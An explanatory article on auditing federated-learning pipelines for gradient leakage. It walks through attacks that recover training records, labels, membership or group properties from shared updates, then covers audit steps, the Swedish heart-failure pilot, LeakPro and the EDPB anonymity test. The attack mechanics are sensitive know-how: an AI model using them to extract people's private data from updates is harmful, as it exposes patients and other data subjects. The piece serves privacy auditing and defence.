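# Auditing training pipelines for gradient leakage: what is checked, how it is measured, and what the results establish

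## How can a shared gradient reveal training data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, or client, which may be a phone, a hospital or a bank, keeps its records on its own equipment, trains the model on them there, and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. Because these changes depend on the records, someone who studies them can sometimes work backwards to the records themselves. Any such disclosure is called gradient leakage. An auditor tests for it by attacking a particular training set-up to find out how much an observer could learn.

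McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on mobile phone data, such as typed text and photographs, that people are reluctant to upload. They argued that sharing updates instead would help privacy, because an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and they expected it to contain much less. The first claim is mathematically true, since no calculation adds information to its input, but the second depends on the model. They note in a footnote that if a model represents a text only by the words that occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

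### Gradients, updates and rounds

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a prediction of what the photograph shows, through a long series of multiplications and additions that use adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far the output is from the correct answer, called the label. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step usually uses the gradient of a batch of examples, which is the average of the examples' gradients.

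Federated training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model. In the simpler scheme, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client computes one gradient over one batch and returns it. The original definition uses the client's whole local dataset as that batch. In FedAvg (federated averaging), each client takes several training steps and returns only the net change in the parameters. The server in both schemes averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts the next round.

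A FedAvg client can take many local steps in a round. For example, it takes 300 if it makes five passes through 600 examples in batches of 10. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey and re-test of the attack literature, that this gives an attacking server less to work with than FedSGD, where it has an exact gradient computed at a model it knows. In FedAvg, the server has the sum of many gradients, and the client computed all but the first at intermediate models the server never saw. Researchers developed most attacks for FedSGD, often with a single example in the batch, and the mechanisms are easiest to follow in that setting.

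### What the server may do

Before testing, an auditor has to decide what powers the attacker has. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies the updates it receives. Under the rules in *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020), this server may store each client's updates and process them separately, but it may not change the model's architecture to suit the attack or send out parameters that do not belong to the model being trained. A malicious server breaks one or both of these restrictions so that the updates leak more.

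Results for servers that tamper with the model are weaker evidence of practical risk than results for servers that don't. Du and colleagues rank the assumptions behind published attacks by how easily a real server could satisfy them. The easiest to satisfy is access to the gradient and the model, which every server has. Next is general knowledge about images, followed by knowledge of the client's data distribution, its training settings, and the statistics of its batches. Tampering with the model is the hardest, because clients can inspect the model they receive and notice that something is wrong with it.

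The two kinds of server are not always easy to tell apart. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) call their server honest-but-curious, although before training starts it prescribes an architecture with extra trainable components whose gradients help the reconstruction. They argue that the components also improve the model and that the server hides nothing. Under the definition in *Inverting Gradients*, a server that chose the architecture to help reconstruction would not count as honest-but-curious. An auditor who uses the term should therefore also record who chose the architecture.

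The observer can also be a client rather than the server. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018), the attacker is a client that takes the difference between two successive versions of the shared model and subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the sum of the other clients' contributions.

### Exact recovery by division

The plainest leak requires no search at all. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias. For an input x, weights w and bias b, the neuron computes

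z = w·x + b

The loss depends on these weights and this bias only through z. Let c be the rate at which the loss changes with z. A small change in any weight changes z by that amount times the corresponding input, so the gradient for the weights is c·x. A small change in the bias changes z by an equal amount, so the gradient for the bias is c. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels c and leaves x.

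Suppose an input has two features, x = (2, 5), and c = 0.3. The client computes a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.3. The server is not given x or c, but it can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover (2, 5) exactly.

If a second example, x = (4, 1) with c = 0.1, is added to the batch, it contributes gradients of (0.4, 0.1) and 0.1. The server receives only the sums, (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4, whose ratio is (2.5, 4.0). This ratio is three quarters of the first example plus one quarter of the second, in proportion to their values of c. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them halves both sums and leaves the ratio unchanged. When the values of c have opposite signs, the ratio can lie outside the range between the two examples. For instance, if c were −0.1 for the second example, the ratio would be (1, 7).

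A layer has many neurons, though, and each has its own ratio. Networks commonly pass z through a rectifier, or ReLU, which outputs zero whenever z is negative. When an example leaves a neuron's output at zero, c is also zero for that example, so it adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. A neuron's ratio therefore reveals an example exactly if no other example in the batch activates that neuron. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) starts from neurons that only one example activates to recover large batches.

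Geiping and colleagues proved that the recovery works for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network, regardless of the other layers, as long as c is nonzero for at least one neuron in the layer. The server recovers the input to that layer. If the layer comes first, this input is the client's data. If it comes last, as in most image classifiers, the input is the network's internal summary of the image, and the server still has to reconstruct the image from it. In a network made only of fully connected layers, the server can work back layer by layer to the original input.

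### Reading the label from the last layer

In the last layer of a classifier, the quantity c reveals the label. The network produces a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, c for each class is the probability the network assigned to it, minus one if it is the true class. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to cat, dog and horse, and the picture shows a horse. The values of c are then 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9. Only the true class can have a negative value, and the bias gradient of the last layer is the list of these values.

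Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG* that the weight gradients also reveal the label, which matters when the layer has no bias. Each class's weight gradient is its c times the same vector of activations, so the true class's gradient points in the opposite direction from the others. This rule holds at any stage of training. In tests on three image datasets, with 1,000 runs each, it found the correct label every time, while an earlier method that estimated the label and image together was right in 79.1% to 89.9% of cases.

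The sign rule needs the gradient of a single example. In a batch, the examples' gradients are averaged, and positive entries can cancel the negative ones that reveal labels. Suppose a batch has two pictures, and cat is the first of three classes and horse the third. The first picture is a horse, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the second is a cat, with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The averaged bias gradient is −0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. Only the cat entry is negative, so the sign rule misses the horse. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) states that the number of times a label occurs still follows from the bias gradient and the network's scores for the batch. In the example, the average probability for "horse" is 0.65. Subtracting the gradient entry of 0.15 gives 0.5, which is one horse in a batch of two. The server does not see the scores, however, and has to estimate them. According to *Privacy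 Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024), the first method for batches worked only when no label was repeated, and a later one approximates the labels when classes repeat.

Labels can themselves be sensitive, for instance when they record what a customer bought. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), an honest-but-curious server estimates the proportions of the labels in a client's data when the shared model is a graph neural network. The server simulates federated training on similar data of its own, records the last-layer gradients that different label proportions produce, and trains a second model to predict the proportions from the gradients. Knowing the labels also helps an attacker reconstruct the inputs, because it removes one unknown from the search.

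### Gradient matching

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which apply a small set of weights across the whole picture, and the simple division does not reach back through them. Gradient matching replaces it with systematic guessing. The server has the model that the client used, so it can compute the gradient that any candidate input would have produced. It then alters the candidate until that gradient resembles the observed one. In symbols, the attacker looks for the input x′ that minimises

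D(∇L(x′, y), g) + λ·R(x′)

Here g is the client's gradient, ∇L(x′, y) is the gradient that the candidate produces with label y, D measures the distance between the two, R is a penalty on implausible inputs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, lay out the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. Infer the label from the last layer.
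2. Fill x′ with random noise.
3. Compute the gradient that x′ and the label produce on the client's model.
4. Measure its distance from the observed gradient and add the penalty.
5. Work out how each pixel affects this total, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop after a fixed number of rounds (24,000 in their own experiments).

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the method. Its attack minimized the squared L2 distance between the two gradients (the sum of the squared differences between their entries), with no penalty term, and searched for the label along with the input. On four sets of small images, the results were almost identical to the originals. The paper also attacked BERT, a language model, by matching gradients over the vectors that represent words and then looking up the nearest word to each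 vector. This recovered three sentences from a conference website nearly verbatim. The paper did much to end the belief, common at the time, that gradients were safe to share.

However, the conditions favored the attacker. The networks had random, untrained weights. Step 5 takes the derivative of a gradient, which requires a smooth network, so Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smoother function and removed the strides that make convolutional layers skip pixels. Larger batches took longer to recover, which they attributed to the many possible orderings of the same examples.

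A year later, *Inverting Gradients* tested how much of this still held in realistic networks, and replaced L2 distance with cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Cosine distance ignores a gradient's length, which mostly reflects how well the model already handles the example, and compares only direction, which carries more information about the example itself. Suppose the observed gradient is (3, 4), and two candidates produce (0.3, 0.4) and (4, 3). The second is much closer by L2 distance, at 1.4 against 4.5, but the first is closer by cosine distance, at 0 against 0.04. Geiping and colleagues also added a smoothness prior, total variation, as the penalty R. It sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for noise and low for most photographs.

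They compared the two approaches on 100 small images using PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a score in decibels that rises as the pixels get closer to the original. On the small, smooth, untrained network from the 2019 paper, the older method scored 46.25 dB and the new one 18.00 dB. On a trained ResNet, a standard type of deep image classifier, the older method scored only 6.90 dB even with 16 restarts, while the new one reached 13.95 dB, enough for recognisable pictures. The near-perfect recoveries of 2019 are therefore weak evidence about networks in ordinary use. Later attacks have improved on both papers, but the objective has hardly changed. In November 2026, Badiya and colleagues still minimise a cosine distance between gradients.

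A close match does not prove that x′ is the client's input. If the gradient has fewer entries than the batch has pixel values, the attacker has too few equations for the unknowns. Large networks have more than enough entries, but *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points to pairs of different inputs that still have the same gradient. The literature calls these pairs twin data. In the 2026 experiments, searches that started from different noise ended at different images with nearly identical gradients, and some of these images had patches in the wrong places.

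### Searching within a generative model

A generative model describes what photographs look like much better than smoothness does. Most of these attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from a collection of images to turn a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a realistic new image of the same kind. The attacker can then search over latent codes z instead of pixels. The objective stays the same, with the generator's output G(z) in place of x′, but every candidate is now a plausible picture.

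The search also has fewer unknowns. One common generator takes a code of 100 numbers, while even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A larger generator takes a code of 8,192 numbers, while a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values.

This restriction limits the reconstruction when the generator cannot produce the client's image. Jeon and colleagues found that their search quickly reached a plausible picture and then stopped improving. They added a second stage, which keeps the code fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters to fit the gradient. They tested this on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, in batches of four, with an untrained ResNet-18. PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy, rose modestly, from 13.78 for a search over pixels to 14.27 for a search over codes and 15.58 for the two stages together. The gain was clearer on LPIPS, a learned measure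 of visible difference on which lower is better, from 0.44 to 0.30.

*GIFD* (2023) argues that the second stage takes a lot of memory and time because it needs a separately adapted generator for every image, and that searching over codes alone recovers what a picture means but not its pixels. Newer attacks use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in many small steps. *GUIDE* (2025) describes how such a model can replace the GAN, with the observed gradient guiding each step, or serve as a denoising tool within the attack.

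A generative prior makes reconstructions hard to interpret, because detail from the generator looks just like detail from the gradient. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack that searches over codes. When they replaced the client's gradient with random noise but kept the correct label, the attack still produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object, using information from the label and the generator. When the client's images came from a different dataset than the generator's, the results did not resemble them even in content. Du and colleagues saw a similar failure on unfamiliar textures and artistic styles.

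An audit that relies on a generative attack should include the same noise test, because a sharp picture of a dog is weak evidence if the attack would have produced a dog anyway. The attacker does not always need a suitable image collection in advance. In a further experiment, Jeon and colleagues trained the generator from the clients' gradients alone and recovered images about as well as with a ready-made generator.

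### Membership and group properties

A client can lose privacy even if no training data is reconstructed. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the client trained on it. The attack is possible because models behave differently on examples they have trained on. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) lists confidence and loss as the usual signs. Melis and colleagues tested whether a given person's location profile was in the training data of a gender classifier. Their attack identified every profile that was in the training data, and 99% of the profiles it flagged were correct.

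In property inference, the attacker learns a property of a group of examples, and that property may be unrelated to the model's task. Melis and colleagues used updates to a model that classified faces by gender or race to infer whether the people in the photographs wore glasses. They could also detect a particular person in a batch where half of the photographs showed other people, with an AUC of 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The attacker needs its own examples with and without the property. It computes gradients for both sets and trains a classifier to tell the gradients apart. Melis and colleagues attribute the leakage to deep networks forming internal representations of many features that the task does not require, which leave traces in the updates.

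They also count something as leakage only if the attacker learns more about the training examples than about other members of the same class. A typical female face generated from a gender classifier does not meet this standard, because it reveals nothing about which women were in the data. Most of the pictures in the random-noise experiment would not meet it either.

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, doubts that these attacks do much harm in practice. He argues that a person can plausibly deny being in the training data unless the data cover a whole population, because the matching record may belong to someone else with the same known characteristics. The attacker learns a confidential fact only if all the matching records contain the same value for it. The argument is strongest for tables with a few columns and seems weaker for a photograph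 or a long private message, where a chance match is unlikely.

Domingo-Ferrer allows for exceptions. If everyone in the training data has a certain disease, learning that someone is in the data reveals their diagnosis. An attacker can also run membership tests on several versions of one person's record, each with a different diagnosis filled in, to see which version was in the data. He considers property inference mostly harmless to individuals because it concerns a dataset as a whole, but says federated learning may be an exception. When the client is a phone holding its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset describes the owner. Melis and colleagues note that differential privacy, which provably limits how much the data can affect what an observer sees, restricts membership inference when it covers single records but does not prevent inference about a group of records.

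## What does an audit of gradient leakage check, and who relies on it?

An auditor of gradient leakage runs attacks like these but also has the client's data, so can compare each reconstruction with the original. Hospitals and companies use the results to decide whether they can safely train a model together. Data protection authorities may consider the results when an organisation claims that nobody can get personal data out of its model.

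Results from one set-up carry over poorly to another. Du and colleagues contrast a realistic batch of 64 images, each 128 by 128 pixels, with an example from the attack literature that has 8 images, each 32 by 32. The realistic batch has 128 times as many pixel values to recover. An auditor should therefore test the set-up that the clients will use, or one as close to it as possible.

### The steps of an audit

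A thorough audit has six steps:

1. Record the configuration: how the clients train, which model they use and what they send.
2. State what the attacker sees and knows.
3. Choose the records that the attacks will try to recover.
4. Run several attacks and tune each one.
5. Run a baseline, which is the same attempt without the gradient.
6. Report the scores, with everything another auditor would need to repeat the test.

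A random sample of target records shows the average person's risk, but it can miss the few people whose records are much easier to recover. The auditor should therefore also deliberately include some unusual records. These people matter legally because the European test for anonymity, described below, has to hold for every person in the data.

A set-up that resists one attack, such as division, may still fail against another, such as gradient matching. Each attack also has settings, such as the weight on the smoothness penalty and the number of restarts, and a poor choice can make a leaky set-up look safe. The auditor can tune these settings on public data of the same kind. Trying each attack first on an easy case, such as a single image and an untrained network, helps to check that the code works. When searches from different starting points end at different images, the auditor should keep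 the one whose gradient best matches the shared gradient, because a real attacker couldn't compare the images with the original.

The baseline attacker has everything except the gradient. For images, the random-noise test of Guo and colleagues provides this baseline. For tables, simple guessing may be enough. Suppose 60% of the patients in a hospital's data are men, and an attack infers the sex correctly for 62 patients out of 100. Always guessing "man" would be right for about 60, so the gradient has added very little.

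The final report should also state how much computing time and expertise the attacks took, because a leak that takes a specialist several weeks to exploit is a different risk from one that anybody could exploit in an afternoon.

### What to record about the set-up

Du and colleagues follow an update through three stages: the client's local training, the model that turns the data into a gradient, and any processing of the update before the client sends it. Adding the data and the participants gives a checklist:

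| Part of the set-up | Facts to record |
|---|---|
| Local training | FedSGD or FedAvg; number of local examples; batch size; passes through the data; total local steps; learning rate; optimiser |
| Model | Architecture, and who chose it; number of parameters; activation functions; type of normalisation layer, and its mode during local training; random or pre-trained starting weights; training round of the attacked update |
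| Client's data | Type and size of each record; number of classes; mix of labels; near-duplicates; unusual records |
| Update | Gradient, net change or complete weights; any stored statistics sent along; compression, rounding, clipping or added noise; secure aggregation |
| Participants | Number of clients per round; how often each one takes part; who sees single updates and who sees only the combined model |

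The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Normalisation layers rescale values as they pass through the network. Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates.

The auditor should take these facts from the code and the training logs, because the running system may differ from the project plan. Auditors can easily overlook how the update is processed. Du and colleagues note that real systems often round gradients to save bandwidth, while attack papers often assume that the server receives them unaltered.

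### Six levels of attacker assumption

The same update can be safe from one attacker and not from another who knows more. The ranking of assumptions by Du and colleagues has six levels, and an audit at each level answers a different question:

| Level | What the attacker has | Question for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gradient, the model, the size of each input and the number of examples | How much does the update reveal by itself? |
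| 1 | General patterns, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels | Does common knowledge about such data fill the gaps? |
| 2 | The distribution of the client's data | How much more can someone with similar data recover? |
| 3 | The client's learning rate, passes, batch size and optimiser | Does imitating the client's local steps help? |
| 4 | The mean and variance of the client's batches, from batch-normalisation layers | How much do these statistics add? |
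| 5 | The power to alter the model or the protocol | How much can a dishonest server extract, and would the clients notice? |

Du and colleagues call levels 2 to 4 strong assumptions because clients do not have to share this information, although a server may sometimes obtain or estimate it. They consider level 5 unrealistic.

An attacker can have the knowledge listed at one level without the knowledge listed at the levels below it. For instance, a server might know every training setting but have no similar data. An audit should therefore list each thing its attacker knows, because "level 3" alone doesn't specify this.

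Moving from level 1 to level 2 changes both the attack and the baseline. A server that knows its clients hold photographs of faces can train a generator on FFHQ, a public collection of faces. The baseline attacker then needs the same generator.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of level 3. Their client trained on small colour photographs in batches of four and sent only the net change after several steps. An attacker who knew the settings could imitate each step, while one who did not treated the whole update as a single step on all the images. After two steps, a search over pixels scored 0.061 on LPIPS with the settings and 0.064 without them (lower means closer to the original). After ten steps, the scores were 0.143 and 0.145. An attack with a generator gained more from the settings after two steps (0.067 against 0.083), but most of this advantage was gone by the third step. These numbers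 show little difference overall, although Du and colleagues write that an attacker without the settings is significantly less effective. In this experiment, an audit that withheld the settings would have reached nearly the same result as one that supplied them.

At level 5 the audit has to examine the clients too. Some malicious servers insert a very large fully connected layer at the front of the model, where its gradients expose the inputs. Du and colleagues expect clients to notice such tampering, but this assumes that clients inspect the model. A hospital's engineers might inspect each one, while a phone app may run whatever the server sends. An auditor can test whether the client software detects tampering by sending it an altered model.

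### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

In the autumn of 2022, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised two care providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, on a plan to use federated learning to predict whether a patient with heart failure would return to hospital within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the providers. According to its *Regulatory Pilot Testbed*, the arrangement let the providers test their ideas in dialogue with IMY and helped IMY understand the technology better.

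IMY's final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes a set-up in which two healthcare providers each train a model on their own patients' records. The records contain details such as sex, age, length of stay and whether the patient came back within 30 days. After an agreed number of passes through the data, each provider sends its model's weights to a central server, which combines the two sets and returns the result for another round. The providers tested this without real patient data.

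The main legal question was whether exchanging weights discloses patient data. The providers had chosen federated learning to avoid such disclosure, and Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret even from other public authorities. IMY considered an attacker at one of the two providers who had the trained joint model and that provider's patient records. Such an attacker would also have much of the level 3 knowledge that Du and colleagues consider typically unavailable to a server, because the providers agreed on the architecture, configuration and number of passes in advance.

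IMY described two attacks. In the first, membership inference, the attacking provider feeds the joint model its own patients' records along with invented ones. It uses the predictions to train a second, "shadow" model that estimates whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker then tries other plausible records and discards matches to its own patients. The remaining matches probably belong to the other provider. The attack works only if the two providers have broadly similar patients. Everyone in the data has heart failure, so a successful match reveals a diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer doubts that membership inference does harm, but he makes an exception for this kind of case.

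In the second attack, model inversion, the attacker starts with a random record and changes its values until the predicted probability of readmission approaches 1. IMY describes such a record as probably part of the training data. That inference is weak because a good model gives a high probability to any high-risk patient, including patients outside the training data. The record may describe a typical high-risk patient rather than a real person, which Melis and colleagues would not count as leakage. An audit would have to check whether the attack finds real training records more often than it finds records of equally sick patients who were not in the training data.

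The providers estimated that either attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might then succeed in some cases. IMY concluded that the local weights might "remember" personal data, and it could not rule out that the training gave each provider access to data about the other's patients. It therefore treated the exchange of weights as a disclosure that needs a legal basis. IMY based this conclusion on how the attacks work and on the providers' estimate of the effort, not on a measured success rate. It also stressed that this conclusion does not apply to every form of federated learning.

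Both attacks use only the joint model, but when there are only two clients, each provider can also work out the other's weights. If the server takes a plain average, and a weight is 0.4 in the provider's own model and 0.5 in the joint one, the other provider must have sent 0.6. Repeating this for every weight yields the other provider's complete update, which makes the gradient attacks of the previous section possible. An audit of a two-client federation therefore has to assume that each client can do what a curious server can.

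After the pilot, the providers appeared to have legal support for training locally but no confirmed basis for exchanging the weights. IMY did not examine whether any exception to the secrecy rules applied. It named possible remedies, including simpler models, less training and differential privacy, but did not investigate them.

### LeakPro

AI Sweden describes LeakPro, a tool for testing how much machine-learning models leak, as a project that followed the work with IMY. The project began because, according to AI Sweden's *LeakPro 1*, researchers had shown many times that an attacker can extract training data, but typically under idealised conditions, and nobody knew whether the risk remained under realistic ones.

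The first phase ran from December 2023 to December 2025 on a budget of SEK 18.4 million. Both care providers from the pilot took part, together with the drug company AstraZeneca, the research institute RISE, and two technology firms, Scaleout and Syndata. IMY was part of a reference group of legal experts.

LeakPro attacks three kinds of target. For a trained model, it runs membership inference and data reconstruction, either with full access to the model or only by querying it. For federated learning, it runs the same two attacks during training, with either the server or a client as the attacker. For synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), it tests, among other things, whether an attacker can single out a person or link records to their source. The software is open source and runs on the user's own computers, so a hospital can test a model without sending patient data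 to an auditor.

A good result on the finished model does not rule out gradient leakage. In federated learning, the server sees individual updates from every round, and these may reveal information that the final model no longer does. An organisation that uses only the trained-model part of LeakPro has not tested those updates.

AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2* describes a second phase, from November 2025 to November 2027, with a budget of SEK 28 million. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funds the project, lists its grant as SEK 13.8 million in *LEAKPRO II* (2025). The security company Recorded Future and another health authority, Region Västmanland, have joined. The project is adding attacks on large language models and diffusion models, as well as ways to tune protections such as differential privacy.

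The second phase is also meant to estimate harm. In AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026), the project manager, Fazeleh Hoseini, points out that the probability of a successful attack does not show how serious the consequences would be. Those also depend on how many records are exposed and how vulnerable the people affected are. The results should feed into data protection impact assessments, which European law requires when processing is likely to put people at high risk. AI Sweden hopes to make these assessments objective rather than subjective guesses. Attacks can provide evidence of how likely a leak is, but estimating how much an exposed diagnosis would hurt someone will still require some judgement.

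Scaleout uses LeakPro in projects with sensitive data to help decide whether those projects can go ahead. RISE sells audits that use it. Charité, the Berlin university hospital, lists its *AI Privacy Risk Testing and Compliance Support* at €130 to €190 an hour, with reductions for some customers. A short engagement takes three to six weeks, and a complex audit takes two to four months. The auditors first make a qualitative assessment of the customer's documents, then simulate attacks. Access to the model and the training data is optional, but without it the customer may receive only the qualitative assessment. Anyone who relies on such a report should check whether the auditor ran any attacks.

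### The European test for anonymity

These results matter to regulators because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. An organisation whose model is anonymous can therefore use it without treating each use as processing personal data. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

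The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation or anyone else, taking into account the training data and procedure, who can access the model, what other information an attacker could get and at what cost, and the available technology. A public model may therefore need tougher tests than one that only employees can use.

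EDPB lists four areas of evidence that authorities may consider:

- Design: the choice of data sources, steps to remove or reduce personal data, training methods such as differential privacy, and limits on what the model outputs.
- Analysis: code reviews, audits of the documents and theoretical arguments that the protections are suitable, including a check that the developers built the system as planned.
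- Testing: the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of attacks on the model, which could include membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction.
- Documentation: impact assessments, the assumed attackers, the ratio of training data to parameters, the test results, and who ran the tests, when and how.

None of this is conclusive alone. The EDPB adds that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm from an organisation's documentation that effective measures were taken, it may also find that the organisation has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

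The opinion's reasoning also seems to apply to updates in transit, although the opinion concerns trained models and its tests were not designed around updates. In FedAvg, the server can add a client's update to the model it sent out and obtain the model that the client trained locally. That model was also trained on personal data, and all of its latest training comes from one client, which may mean one person if the client is a phone.

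### The 2026 inquiry

In June 2026, the Swedish government inquiry Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen published *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (SOU 2026:44). The report examined how public bodies could share data using privacy-enhancing technology, which includes federated learning, differential privacy and computation on encrypted data. Such techniques were still rare. Of 38 public bodies sent a survey in 2025, 23 replied, and only two of these used federated learning, while 20 used ordinary anonymisation.

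The inquiry regards federated learning as a safeguard because the training data stay where they are, but it does not consider it sufficient. It cites IMY's report on the risk that a shared model contains personal data, and it sees a need to combine federated learning with other protections. It notes that the heart-failure pilot did not test such a combination, and that doing so might have changed IMY's conclusions. Participants also still need a legal basis for sharing data, because federated learning does not provide one. The pilot left that question open. The inquiry found that information on whether projects like the pilot continued is usually missing.

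In 2022, Norway's data protection authority reached a milder conclusion about a similar plan. Banks there wanted to take turns training a joint model to detect money laundering, with a check for data leakage after each turn. According to the inquiry, the authority judged the risk of someone reconstructing personal data to be low, but hard to assess because the technique was new.

The inquiry found no general guidelines for testing whether people can be re-identified. Without them, public bodies may protect data more than they need to, which makes it less useful, or decide not to share it at all. One existing method is the motivated-intruder test, in which a competent person without specialist training tries to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The intruder may use the internet, libraries and information from public authorities, but may not break into computers or commit other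 crimes. This is a poor test for gradient leakage because attacking an update takes specialist knowledge, and the server doesn't have to break in to get the updates, since the clients send them. A system could easily pass the test even if a skilled person at the server could still recover records.

The inquiry wants Sweden's Agency for Digital Government to work with IMY and other authorities to give guidance on assessing the risk of re-identification. It would initially prioritise synthetic data and differential privacy. The inquiry also proposes trials of differential privacy in health care and of secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without sharing their data with each other. It proposes no trials devoted to federated learning.

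## Do larger batches and more local training protect the data?

Larger batches and more local training both blend more examples into each update, and most attacks that search for a matching gradient do worse as a result. Blending may destroy the information needed to recover the examples, so that no attack could succeed, or it may only make that information too hard for current methods to find. An auditor needs to know which, because a better search could still recover the examples if the information survives.

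### Why averaging makes gradient matching harder

A gradient has one entry per model parameter regardless of batch size, so each extra example adds values for the attacker to find but no equations. A batch of 64 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 196,608 values. Errors in different images can also cancel out in the averaged gradient, so a candidate batch can match it well even if none of its images is right.

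Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error that remains after gradient matching:

error ≤ (1 − μ/(μ + L))^I · E₀ + κ · √(2·B·C·H·W·(μ + L)) / μ

The error is the distance between the reconstructed batch and the real one, E₀ is its starting value, and I is the number of search steps. B is the batch size, and each image has C colour channels, height H and width W, so the batch contains B·C·H·W pixel values. μ and L are the lowest and highest rates at which the search objective curves upwards. κ is an upper limit on how far the search direction at one round's model can differ from the average over several rounds.

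The part with E₀ shrinks towards zero as the search goes on. The rest remains however long the search runs, and it is larger for bigger batches and images, growing with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Going from 1 image to 64 multiplies it by 8, and going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies it by 7.

The proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Gradient matching on a neural network rarely has this shape. With a bowl-shaped objective, searches from different starting points would all end at the same image, but in the experiments of Badiya and colleagues they did not. An upper limit on the error also cannot show that data are safe, because the real error may be far below it.

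The formula is also weaker evidence than it looks because it measures the distance over the whole batch, and that distance grows with the square root of the number of pixel values even if the error per pixel stays the same. If μ, L and κ stay the same, the limit therefore allows every image in a batch of 64 to be reconstructed as accurately as a single image. The evidence that individual reconstructions get worse comes from experiments. When Guo and colleagues ran the cosine-distance attack of Geiping and colleagues on three image datasets, reconstruction quality fell as the batch size or resolution increased.

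Du and colleagues prove that if a model has fewer parameters than the batch has input values, at least one different batch produces exactly the same gradient. For a model with 100,000 parameters and a batch with 196,608 pixel values, even a perfect gradient match would not prove that the attacker had found the client's images.

The theorem does not guarantee that batches below the limit can be recovered, because a large model's gradient can still have many entries that add nothing new. Du and colleagues expect attacks to fail in practice well before the batch has as many values as the model has parameters. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that their ResNet10, a small image classifier, has 4.9 million parameters when set up for handwritten digits, 48 times the number of pixel values in a batch of 128 digits. The theorem also does not rule out a good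 approximation above the limit. In another experiment, their attack reached a PSNR of 22.16 dB on a batch of 64 skin images at 224 by 224 pixels, which has 9.6 million values, nearly twice the number of model parameters. This was probably possible because neighbouring pixels are so alike that a photograph contains far fewer independent values than pixels.

Fan and colleagues argue that attacks usually fail because they search badly, and rarely because different inputs have the same gradient. They ran an older attack on single images and found that it stopped at noisy pictures whose gradients were still 0.15 to 0.2 away from the real image's. Adding random noise to the real image, at 16 out of 255 brightness levels, moved its gradient by less than 0.1. The search had therefore stopped too early, and the noisy pictures were not alternative solutions. This is good evidence for single images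 but weaker evidence for batches, where errors can cancel.

### Batch size in experiments

Du and colleagues tested four matching attacks on a ResNet-18 under FedSGD, with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but performed poorly beyond those limits. Searching within a generative model helped with the larger inputs.

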